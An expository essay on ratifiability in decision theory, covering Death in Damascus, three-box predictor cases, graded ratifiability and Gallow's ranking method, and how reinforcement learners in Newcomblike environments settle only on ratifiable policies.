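Gallow shows that if a stable theory obeys the sure-thing principle, we can add the same number to both figures in a column, or multiply both by the same positive number, without changing the theory's verdict. To see why, suppose we add a state that is possible only if the man stays, and in which both acts have the same result. This brings the figures in the first column closer together and doesn't change the second column. But under the sure-thing principle he should ignore the new state, so the verdict can't change.

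If we subtract 0.2 from both figures in the first column and divide by 0.6, we get 0 and 1. The table is now the same as the one for the even version without an earthquake, where the acts are equally good. The theory therefore implies both that staying is better and that it isn't.

Besides stability and the sure-thing principle, the proof needs two fairly modest assumptions. First, an act is irrational if its best result is below some fixed amount that every alternative is sure to exceed. Second, a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like a known one. CDT avoids the contradiction because it is unstable. If the man sets aside a state that is possible only if he stays, he also becomes less confident that he will stay, and CDT takes this into account.

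The ratifiability test uses only the figures in a table like this one, so it doesn't depend on how likely the man thinks he is to stay. But it rejects both acts here, and Gallow requires that a stable theory rank them. One of his examples of a stable theory does better by permitting every act that has a positive probability in some equilibrium. In the earthquake case, the only equilibrium is a 62.5 percent chance of staying, so the theory permits leaving as well as staying, contrary to the sure-thing principle.

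Gallow notes that Joyce's theory isn't stable by Gallow's definition, because its advice can depend on the agent's initial beliefs, but that it still violates the principle. If the man deliberates as Joyce recommends, he ends up indifferent between the cities, with or without the risk of an earthquake in Aleppo.

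## Three options: when the only ratifiable act is a bad one

The ratifiability rule gives no verdict in Death in Damascus. With three options, it can also fail by requiring the act that looks worst. Egan rejected lexical ratificationism for this reason. That view falls back on EDT only when no act is ratifiable, so the fallback doesn't apply when a bad act is ratifiable.

Egan's example, the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, comes from the philosopher Anil Gupta. Paul can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. As *Problems for Decision Theories* describes the case, most cigar smokers have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them than cigars and abstaining very harmful. Most cigarette smokers would do better with cigars and worse if they smoked neither. Non-smokers do best by not smoking.

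Whether Paul supposes that he smokes cigars or cigarettes, the other looks better. Only abstaining is ratifiable. But if Paul is wavering between cigars and cigarettes, abstaining seems to be the one option he can rule out. Egan concluded that cases like this refute every form of ratificationism.

### Three boxes

Suppose an agent may open one of three boxes and keep what is inside. A predictor who is practically never wrong has already filled them, using these invented amounts:

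| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Predictor expected B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Predictor expected C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we treat the predictor as perfect, each row also gives the expected utilities of the three acts on the supposition that the agent opens the box the predictor expected. Supposing that she opens A, B is better by 1, and vice versa. Supposing that she opens C, the other boxes are empty, so C is best. Only C is ratifiable, so the rule requires her to open it, even though people who open A or B get 9 and people who open C get 1.

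The case is very close to one that Skyrms published in 1984, which Gallow calls Three Shells in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. The only important difference is that the third option in Three Shells pays 1 whatever the predictor expected.

A causal theorist can't object to C just because the people who open it end up poorer, since two-boxers also end up poorer and she doesn't count that as a reason against two-boxing. Someone who opens C would have got nothing from A or B, so they have done as well as they could given what the boxes contained.

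Her objection has to be about the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that the predictor did not expect C, and thinks A and B equally likely. Opening A or B is then worth about 9.4 to the agent, and opening C is worth 0.01. The rule still requires C, because the ratifiability test doesn't use the agent's current beliefs about the prediction.

*Problems for Decision Theories* defends the rule's answer. In Gupta's case, Paul's final decision is evidence about his health, but his earlier leanings are not. If he decides not to smoke because of ratificationism, he gains strong evidence that he lacks the conditions that would make abstaining harmful, so abstaining probably is best for him. But someone who avoids C because of a different theory gains equally strong evidence that C is empty. The defence shows that C is a good choice for people who are going to choose it, but this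 gives no one else a reason to choose it.

According to the blog post, Egan answered that a decision theory should also let us criticise other people's choices. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that he should have abstained when abstaining would probably have harmed him. The post responds that we can't give advice about someone else in these cases until we see what they decide, and it defends the rule only as guidance for the person choosing.

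### An extra box

The rule's advice also depends on an option that seems irrelevant. If we remove box B, opening A and opening C are both ratifiable. If the agent also thinks the predictor is equally likely to have expected A or C, then A is worth 4.5 and C is worth 0.5, so the rule selects A, although it requires C when B is available.

In an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner orders steak instead of chicken, hears that there is also fish, and changes his order to chicken. He violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On one version, if you should reject an option when you have only two, adding a third can't make that option the right choice. Ellery Eells and William Harper examined how ratifiability relates to this principle in a 1991 paper.

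Some apparent violations are harmless because the new option is informative. A diner might switch from steak to chicken if the fish on the menu made him suspect that the kitchen was bad at steak. Box B isn't informative in this way, because it doesn't change what is in A or what opening A indicates about the prediction. It only means that someone who opens A will know she could have had 1 more. A defender of ratifiability has to hold that regret over a loss of 1 is enough to exclude an act that pays 9.

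### Starting beliefs

Plain CDT avoids box C unless the agent is already very confident that the predictor expected it. If she gives each prediction a probability of one third, A and B are each worth (9 + 10 + 0)/3 ≈ 6.33 and C is worth 0.33. More generally, let q be her probability that the predictor expected C, and suppose she thinks A and B equally likely otherwise. Then

U(A) = U(B) = 9.5(1 − q) and U(C) = q.

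CDT switches to recommending C when q exceeds 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. Since the predictor is perfect, q is also her probability of opening C. So CDT can recommend different choices to two agents who agree about the boxes and the predictor, if only one of them already expects to open C.

Deliberation doesn't remove this difference. Under the rule Mary used to revise her probabilities, an agent who starts with equal probabilities lowers her chance of opening C from 33 percent to 2.6 percent in one round, and to less than 0.01 percent in the next. She ends up evenly divided between A and B. An agent who starts 95 percent sure that she will open C goes to 97.4 percent, then 99.3 percent, and ends up certain. Both reach an equilibrium, and Full Information gives neither a reason to keep deliberating.

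Schwarz calls such a confident starting point implausible in a similar case, but he adds that agents can also reach the worse equilibrium from equal probabilities. Suppose box C contains 15 instead of 1 when the predictor expected C. An agent who starts with equal probabilities values C at 5 and the others at 6.33, so her deliberation leads her to A or B and she gets 9. If it had led her to C, she would have got 15. C is still the only ratifiable act, so the ratifiability rule gives the more profitable advice here.

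It is strange for advice to depend on such predictions. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives the example of a man facing Death who knows that he is lazy and will probably stay in Aleppo. Following an argument of Joyce's, the paper denies that this is a good reason for him to go to Damascus, since he can create conclusive evidence that he won't stay by choosing to leave.

In an example from Gallow, a fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in the city she predicted the agent would visit, and she tends to guess Damascus. The chance of finding cake is 0.9 for someone who goes to Damascus and 0.6 for someone who goes to Aleppo. Both acts are ratifiable, and CDT favours Aleppo only if the agent is more than 80 percent sure she will go there. If the agent starts by treating the two cities as equally likely, CDT favours Damascus. But if five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and only one leads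 to Damascus, and she treats the six roads as equally likely, she starts out 83 percent sure of going to Aleppo. CDT then favours Aleppo, even though the extra roads don't change anything she cares about.

She can also change her starting point whenever she likes. An agent who is 90 percent sure of going to Aleppo can form the intention to go to Damascus. That gives her good evidence that she will go there, and CDT then favours Damascus. Gallow finds it odd that a theory should forbid her to go to Damascus when she may form the intention to go and, once she has formed it, may act on it.

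A causal theorist can reply that the agent's first inclination may be evidence of where the cake is. Gallow accepts that it sometimes is. But the agent may not be able to observe her own probabilities, or she may not choose by CDT. A follower of EDT always goes to Damascus, so his initial confidence that he will go to Aleppo is no evidence about what the godmother predicted. Under CDT, he would still be open to criticism for ignoring that confidence.

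On a merged graph, where an arrow runs from choice to prediction, CDT's recommendation in the three-box case does not depend on the agent's starting beliefs. The agent gets 9 under do(A) or do(B) and 1 under do(C), so CDT recommends A or B, and both are ratifiable. But the merged graph fails the forced-hand test, and on an accurate graph CDT still needs a value for q.

### Weaker tests

*Tournament Decision Theory* considers a rule that permits an act only if it is ratifiable and also has the highest causal expected utility. With equal starting probabilities, the agent no longer has to open C, but the rule also excludes A and B because they aren't ratifiable, leaving no permitted act. The paper also describes a more permissive variant that allows every act when none is ratifiable, but this exception doesn't apply here because C is ratifiable.

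Weakening the test is more promising. Johan Gustafsson answered Egan in 2011 with a new version of ratificationism, which he argued gives the right advice in the smoking lesion, the Psychopath Button and the Three-Option Smoking Lesion. To get the last case right, a revision can't let the ratifiability of one act rule out the others.

A simple rule that does so would discard an act only if the same rival looks better whichever act the agent supposes she performs. She would then take the remaining act with the highest evidential value. All three boxes pass this test, and A and B have the highest evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing fails because two-boxing looks better on both suppositions. Pressing the button and refraining both pass in Paul's case, and refraining has the higher evidential value.

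The drawback of the weaker test is that it can bring back what causal theorists see as EDT's mistake. Suppose we add a third act to Newcomb's problem, walking away, which normally pays nothing. If the predictor expected the agent to walk away, it left $10 for her at the door, nothing in the opaque box and a $1 fine in the transparent one. Supposing that she walks away, one-boxing is worth 0 and two-boxing is worth −1. Two-boxing is therefore no longer better on every supposition, so one-boxing passes the weaker test, and it has by far the highest evidential value. Adding an option worth at most $10 has changed the rule's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing. The original ratifiability condition would still have excluded one-boxing.

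Schwarz keeps the original condition and changes the list of options instead. He suggests that an agent really chooses a state of decision or indecision, so being evenly undecided between A and B is itself an option. If the predictor can foresee only that she will be undecided, and fills the boxes for A or for B with equal probability, this option is worth 9.5. It is ratifiable because A and B are then also worth 9.5 each. Opening C is ratifiable too, but it is worth only 1, so the variant rule that ranks ratifiable options by U(A | A) selects indecision.

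This repair works only if indecision hides the final choice from the predictor. Otherwise the undecided agent gets 9, and the mixture isn't ratifiable, as Plommer showed for mixed acts in Damascus. Schwarz also asks what an agent should do if she simply dislikes being undecided.

### How badly does an act fail?

The ratifiability test treats a loss of 1 in the same way as a loss of 1,000. David James Barnett's theory of graded ratifiability measures the difference. As Gallow presents it, the agent first supposes that she does A and works out how much better A looks than B. We can call this the margin of A over B:

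M(A, B) = U(A | A) − U(B | A).

She then supposes that she does B and works out M(B, A) in the same way. She should prefer the act with the larger margin. When there are only two acts, this is the same as Demski's gain rule, and by this rule she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

For the three boxes, the margins are:

| Pair | Margin of the first over the second | Margin of the second over the first | Preference |
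|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| A and C | 9 | 1 | A |
| B and C | 9 | 1 | B |

The agent should open A or B. None of these figures depends on how likely she thinks she is to open any box.

But sometimes an agent should surely use what she knows about her choice. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it is always rationally permissible to knowingly choose your best option. The three boxes seem to be an example. An agent who knows she will open C knows that A and B are empty and that C contains 1, yet on Barnett's rule she should still prefer A. It is hard to see how declining to open a box she knows is empty could be irrational if acts are judged by their effects.

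Graded ratifiability has another problem when there are more than two options. Gallow describes three boxes called P, Q and R. If the predictor expected P, it put $50 in R. If it expected Q, it put $150 in P, and if it expected R, it put $100 in Q. It is right 80 percent of the time and makes each possible mistake 10 percent of the time. The expected utilities are:

| | Supposing she takes P | Supposing she takes Q | Supposing she takes R |
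|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
| Take Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Take R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

P's margin over Q is 5 and Q's margin over P is −110, so P wins by 115. By the same calculation, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15. On Barnett's rule, she prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, so whichever she takes, she prefers another option. Barnett recognises that his theory leads to such cycles, which Gallow considers irrational.

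In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood tries to stay as close as possible to CDT while accommodating Egan's cases. He avoids cycles by giving each act a single score. To calculate it, he subtracts each state's benchmark from what the act would achieve in that state, then averages the differences, weighting each by the probability of the state given the act. According to Gallow, this rule agrees with Barnett's when there are two acts and each state's benchmark is the average of what they would achieve in that state.

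With that benchmark, boxes A and B each score 9 − 19/3 ≈ 2.67 and C scores 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67, so the agent should open A or B. But the scores depend on how many options there are. Suppose there are eight identical A boxes, and neither the predictor nor the payoffs distinguish between them. When the predictor expected A, the average over the ten boxes is 8.2, so opening an A box scores only 0.8. When it expected C, the average is 0.1, so C scores 0.9. B scores 0.1. The agent should now open C, although the extra boxes add no new payoffs.

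### Gallow's list

Gallow designed his theory to avoid both cycles and this sensitivity to copies. He starts from Barnett's comparisons, but treats them as reasons of different strengths that can outweigh one another. The agent does the following:

1. Compare every pair of acts, and record which has the larger margin and by how much.
2. List the resulting preferences in order of strength.
3. Work down the list, crossing out any preference that would form a cycle with the stronger ones she has kept.

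In his example with P, Q and R, she keeps P over Q (115) and Q over R (80), then crosses out R over P (15), so she should take P. Gallow adapted the method from a voting system devised by Nicolaus Tideman, replacing the size of a majority with the strength of a reason. When two equally strong preferences compete, she considers each permissible way of ordering them and may choose any act that ranks first under at least one.

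There is no cycle among our boxes A, B and C, so Gallow's answer is the same as Barnett's. Gallow proves that adding a copy of an act never changes which of the other acts are permissible, and that an act that beats every rival in a direct comparison always comes first overall. But his theory doesn't fully satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent choosing between only P and R should take R, but if Q is added, she should take P.

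In a case that Gallow credits to Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, his theory recommends an act that is worse than another in every state. A predictor has put $100 in a black box or a white box, whichever she thinks the agent won't point to. If he points with his left hand, her prediction is always correct. If he uses his right hand, she is right only half the time, but he pays a $1 fee. Wherever the money is, pointing to a box with the left hand earns him $1 more than pointing to the same box with the right. Yet agents who point with the left hand get nothing, while those who use the right get $49 on average.

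Gallow's theory recommends the right hand. The reason to point to the black box with the right hand, instead of the white one with the left, has a strength of 98. The reason to switch to the left hand for the same box has a strength of only 2, so the theory disregards it. Gallow admits that many causal theorists will dislike this result, since two-boxers often defend their choice on the grounds that it is better in every state. He compares the case to God offering you as many days in heaven as you name. Every number is worse than some larger one, but that can't make every choice irrational. The comparison is imperfect, because someone with four options could restrict himself to the two that aren't worse than another in every state.

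Gallow's theory also conflicts with the causal sure-thing principle. In the even version of Death in Damascus with an infallible book, staying and leaving both have a margin of −1, so they tie. Suppose we add an irrelevant state, like the one in Gallow's proof, in which the result is the same in both cities. If this state has a 20 percent chance when the man stays and no chance when he leaves, staying has a margin of −0.8, so the theory favours it.

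### A long series of repairs

The LessWrong commenter who called ratifiability clunky could cite this history as evidence, since most of the repairs have created new problems.

Still, philosophers often revise theories in response to counterexamples, and CDT itself became popular because of Newcomb's problem. A more useful test is whether each revision has a justification apart from the case that prompted it. The fallback to EDT doesn't seem to have one, since someone who thinks EDT compares acts in the wrong way has no reason to trust it just because nothing is ratifiable.

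Gallow's use of margins has a better justification. CDT compares two acts by U(A) − U(B), which is how much more the agent expects A to improve the world than B would. Gallow calculates the same difference using the beliefs she would have if she chose A. He agrees with EDT that what an act would indicate matters, but he thinks the relevant evidence is about how much the act improves the world, not how good the world already is. In his view, she should count this evidence because she can foresee it before she chooses. Margins then replace CDT's formula, so ratifiability is no longer a filter added to it.

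This justification is less complete for three or more options. The idea of improving the world doesn't by itself explain why an agent should resolve cycles the way Tideman's voting method does, and the rules for ties are even more complicated. Gallow defends the method on the grounds that an agent who can't respond to all her reasons should respond to the strongest.

These revisions would have been needed even with a better causal graph. Barnett, Wedgwood and Gallow can all accept that the predictor's expectation and the agent's choice have a common cause, but they disagree with CDT about which probabilities to use once the graph is drawn.

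## Learning agents: ratifiability as a condition for settling down

A version of the ratifiability condition arises in reinforcement learning without anyone adding it. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which acts earn the most reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that many standard learning programs can settle only on ratifiable behaviour. The LessWrong commenter who called ratifiability clunky, by contrast, thought it was an ad hoc addition that philosophers had made to CDT.

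### Learning the value of each act

The paper's first example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving will probably do better, because the accidents it prevents matter more than the extra time it takes. But if the car always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they may cut in front of it. Its journeys then take longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

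A policy gives the probability of each act in each situation. The car's rewards depend on its policy as well as on what it does today. Bell and colleagues call such a problem a Newcomblike decision process. It resembles a game, except that the other drivers may respond to the policy in any way, rational or not.

The learners they study estimate the average reward of each act. In a problem with only one situation, a learner that takes act A and receives reward r changes its estimate Q(A) to

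(1 − α)Q(A) + αr.

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher rate gives more weight to the latest reward. The learner usually takes acts with high estimates, but sometimes tries others in case it has underrated them. It needs no causal graph and no beliefs about what its acts indicate.

### Why learning stops only at ratifiable policies

Let q(A | π) be the true average reward of act A while the learner follows policy π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it gives a positive probability has the highest value of q(A | π). Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one, on two assumptions:

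- In the long run, the learner almost always takes the acts with the highest estimates.
- If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true averages under that policy.

Several common learning methods meet the second assumption if the learner keeps trying every act, its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the environment responds continuously, so that a tiny change of policy has only a tiny effect.

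The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learner settled on a policy that included act A, although act B yielded 5 more under that policy. The learner's estimate for B would eventually exceed its estimate for A by almost 5. It would then almost entirely stop taking A, so it would not have settled on that policy.

A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck on an act that isn't ratifiable. The only guarantee is that the acts it still takes do equally well, which is trivially true if it always takes the same one. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner could one-box forever because it never discovers that taking both boxes would add a thousand dollars.

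Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. For each policy, they hold fixed the environment it produces and collect the policies that would be best in that environment. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one policy belongs to its own collection. Without continuity, a strongly ratifiable policy may not exist. For example, suppose Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to visit, and to Damascus if the chances are equal. Whatever the man's policy, he would do better to always go to the city Death doesn't visit.

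In the continuous version of Death in Damascus, Death foresees only the man's policy, so an even mixture of the cities is ratifiable. If the predictor in the three-box case also knows only the policy, an even mixture of A and B is ratifiable, but always opening C is ratifiable too. A learner that starts by opening C nearly every time could therefore settle on C and earn 1 instead of 9.5.

### Newcomb's problem as a repeated game

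Suppose a learner one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p but can't foresee each choice, fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing earns 1,000,000p + 1,000. The learner's overall average is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

Always one-boxing is the best policy. But two-boxing pays $1,000 more at every value of p, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

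We can follow the decline with a "softmax" learner, which takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β). The number β, called the temperature, controls how much it experiments. At high temperatures it chooses almost at random, and as β falls it concentrates on the act with the higher estimate. If its estimates are accurate, it arrives at these figures:

| Temperature | Chance of one-boxing | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Overall average |
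|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47.5% | $475,000 | $476,000 | $475,500 |
| 1,000 | 26.9% | $268,900 | $269,900 | $269,700 |
| 100 | 0.005% | $45 | $1,045 | $1,045 |
| Limit | 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

As the learner gets better at picking the act that pays more, it gets poorer.

Not every learner ends up this way, because the theorem covers only policies that converge. A learner might record its lifetime average for each act, take the act with the higher average and rarely experiment. Suppose it starts by one-boxing, so it nearly always gets the million. Its first experiment with two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and it switches. The predictor sees the new policy and leaves the box empty, so the next round pays $1,000. Two-boxing now averages $501,000, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. It will need about a thousand more experiments before two-boxing has the higher average again. Its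 policy never quite settles, but it earns close to a million in almost every round. What Bell and colleagues prove about how often learners take each act is consistent with this behavior.

The result differs again in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that this makes it an ordinary learning problem. One-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 whatever the policy, so the learner one-boxes. That policy is ratifiable by their definition but not by Skyrms's, because if the learner supposes that it one-boxes, two-boxing would pay $1,000 more.

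The learner can't apply Skyrms's test, because it never observes what two-boxing would have paid in a round where it one-boxed. The two definitions agree if the policy screens off the act from the environment, which Demski assumed when he argued that EDT and CDT coincide. So learning leads to the philosophers' condition only when the predictor knows nothing about the act beyond the policy.

### When learning never settles

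A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimate except in a small and shrinking fraction of rounds, ε, when it tries something else. In Death in Damascus, such a learner can't converge if it keeps exploring, because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. It goes to one city almost every time until the other looks better, then switches. Death knows the learner's current policy and nearly always finds it, even if the learner visits both cities equally often over its lifetime. Choosing each city with equal probability in every round would let the learner survive half the time.

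Softmax learners can randomize between actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus with rewards of 10 for surviving, 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo, and 0 for meeting Death in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, the learners reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

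But softmax fails in the "Repellor Problem", which Bell and colleagues constructed for the purpose. It has three acts, and the only ratifiable policy is to take them equally often. Near that policy, an act's average reward is roughly five times its own probability plus the probability of the next act in a cycle. An act that becomes slightly more common than the others therefore pays more, and the learner takes it more often still. The proof that the policy almost surely never converges assumes that:

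- the learner tries every act infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for all of them;
- rewards are noisy enough that its estimates never tie exactly;
- tiny differences between estimates come to have ever larger effects on its choices, as they do when the temperature falls to zero.

Bell and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations, the learners kept cycling between the three moves, but the researchers haven't proved that the cycling must continue.

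Later work replaces the single policy with a random draw from many. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies learners whose predictions change the data they are predicting. A learner has "no regret" if its average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A random draw from all the models such a learner has used is stable in the long run, even if the environment responds discontinuously.

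*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this doesn't fully hold for problems where the policy also changes how one situation leads to another. A mixture can always pass a weaker test that considers only small departures from the current policies. But in one of the paper's examples, every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount.

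### Varying acts and varying policies

The causal graph for these problems is

act ← policy → environment,

with further arrows from act and environment to the reward.

In each round, the learner draws an act at random from its policy, and the environment can't foresee the draw. Comparing the rewards of different acts is therefore a fair test of what each act causes. But the environment responds to the same policy whichever act the learner draws, so this comparison can't reveal how the environment would respond to a different policy. In Newcomb's problem, the learner correctly finds that two-boxing adds $1,000, but it never estimates how its policy affects whether the million is in the box.

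A learner could estimate the effect of that arrow by varying its whole policy. If it one-boxed with probability 0.2 for a thousand rounds and 0.8 for the next thousand, it would average about $200,800 per round and then $800,200. Each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds an average of $10,000 from the opaque box and loses $10 from the transparent one. The learner that used lifetime averages benefited from this effect by accident, because it pooled rewards from different policies.

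MacDermott and colleagues describe the corresponding experiment on a group of similar agents, in which the experimenter randomly assigns decision rules rather than acts.

Programs that evaluate whole policies already exist. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a small Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. It one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55 percent, which is the best policy. But the program received the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to discover the arrow.

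Learning the causal arrow from the agent's policy to its rewards is harder. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes a stable policy, which is best in the environment that results from it, from an optimal policy, which gets the highest reward after the environment has responded. In a version of the paper's example, a learner takes act a with probability θ, and the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b. Always taking b is stable and gives a reward of 0.5. Taking a a quarter of the time gives an average reward of 0.525, even though b is then the better act in every round.

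Their method repeatedly retrains the learner, treating the latest environment as fixed each time, and converges to a stable policy if the environment isn't too sensitive. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead make small changes to the whole policy and compare the total rewards. They prove that this reaches an approximately optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomness outweighs the environment's sensitivity.

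### Is a stopping point a reason?

The convergence theorem weakens the charge that ratifiability is arbitrary. A learner that keeps testing every act and favours the most rewarding ones can't settle on an unratifiable policy, although it may never settle at all. But the theorem only describes where such a learner can settle, and doesn't give someone deciding what to do a reason to choose a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues leave open whether ratifiability is a sound principle of rationality, and note that the best policy is ratifiable in Death in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem.

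Some other learners settle on policies that aren't ratifiable. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reviews work on learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. Softmax learners of the kind discussed here and learners that minimise regret learn to defect, but several other methods learn to cooperate. Cooperation isn't ratifiable, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy's policy is. If learning a policy were enough to justify it, both cooperation and defection would be justified.

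A causal theorist can defend a learner that has settled on two-boxing by pointing out that it would lose $1,000 if it one-boxed in a single round. This is a good defence of the act, but the predictor reads the learner's policy before filling the box, so the policy influences whether the million is there. If the learner can choose its policy before then, CDT itself recommends a policy of one-boxing. The ratifiability test can't lead the learner to that policy, because it compares acts in the environment that the current policy has created. It therefore leaves out the million that the learner would get by changing its policy.

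One could still propose a standard for learners as a requirement of rationality, but it would need its own defence and needn't favour ratifiable acts. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) requires an agent to keep testing hypotheses about what to do and to follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. It shows that agents who meet this standard can converge to any combination of strategies that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone, including mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.
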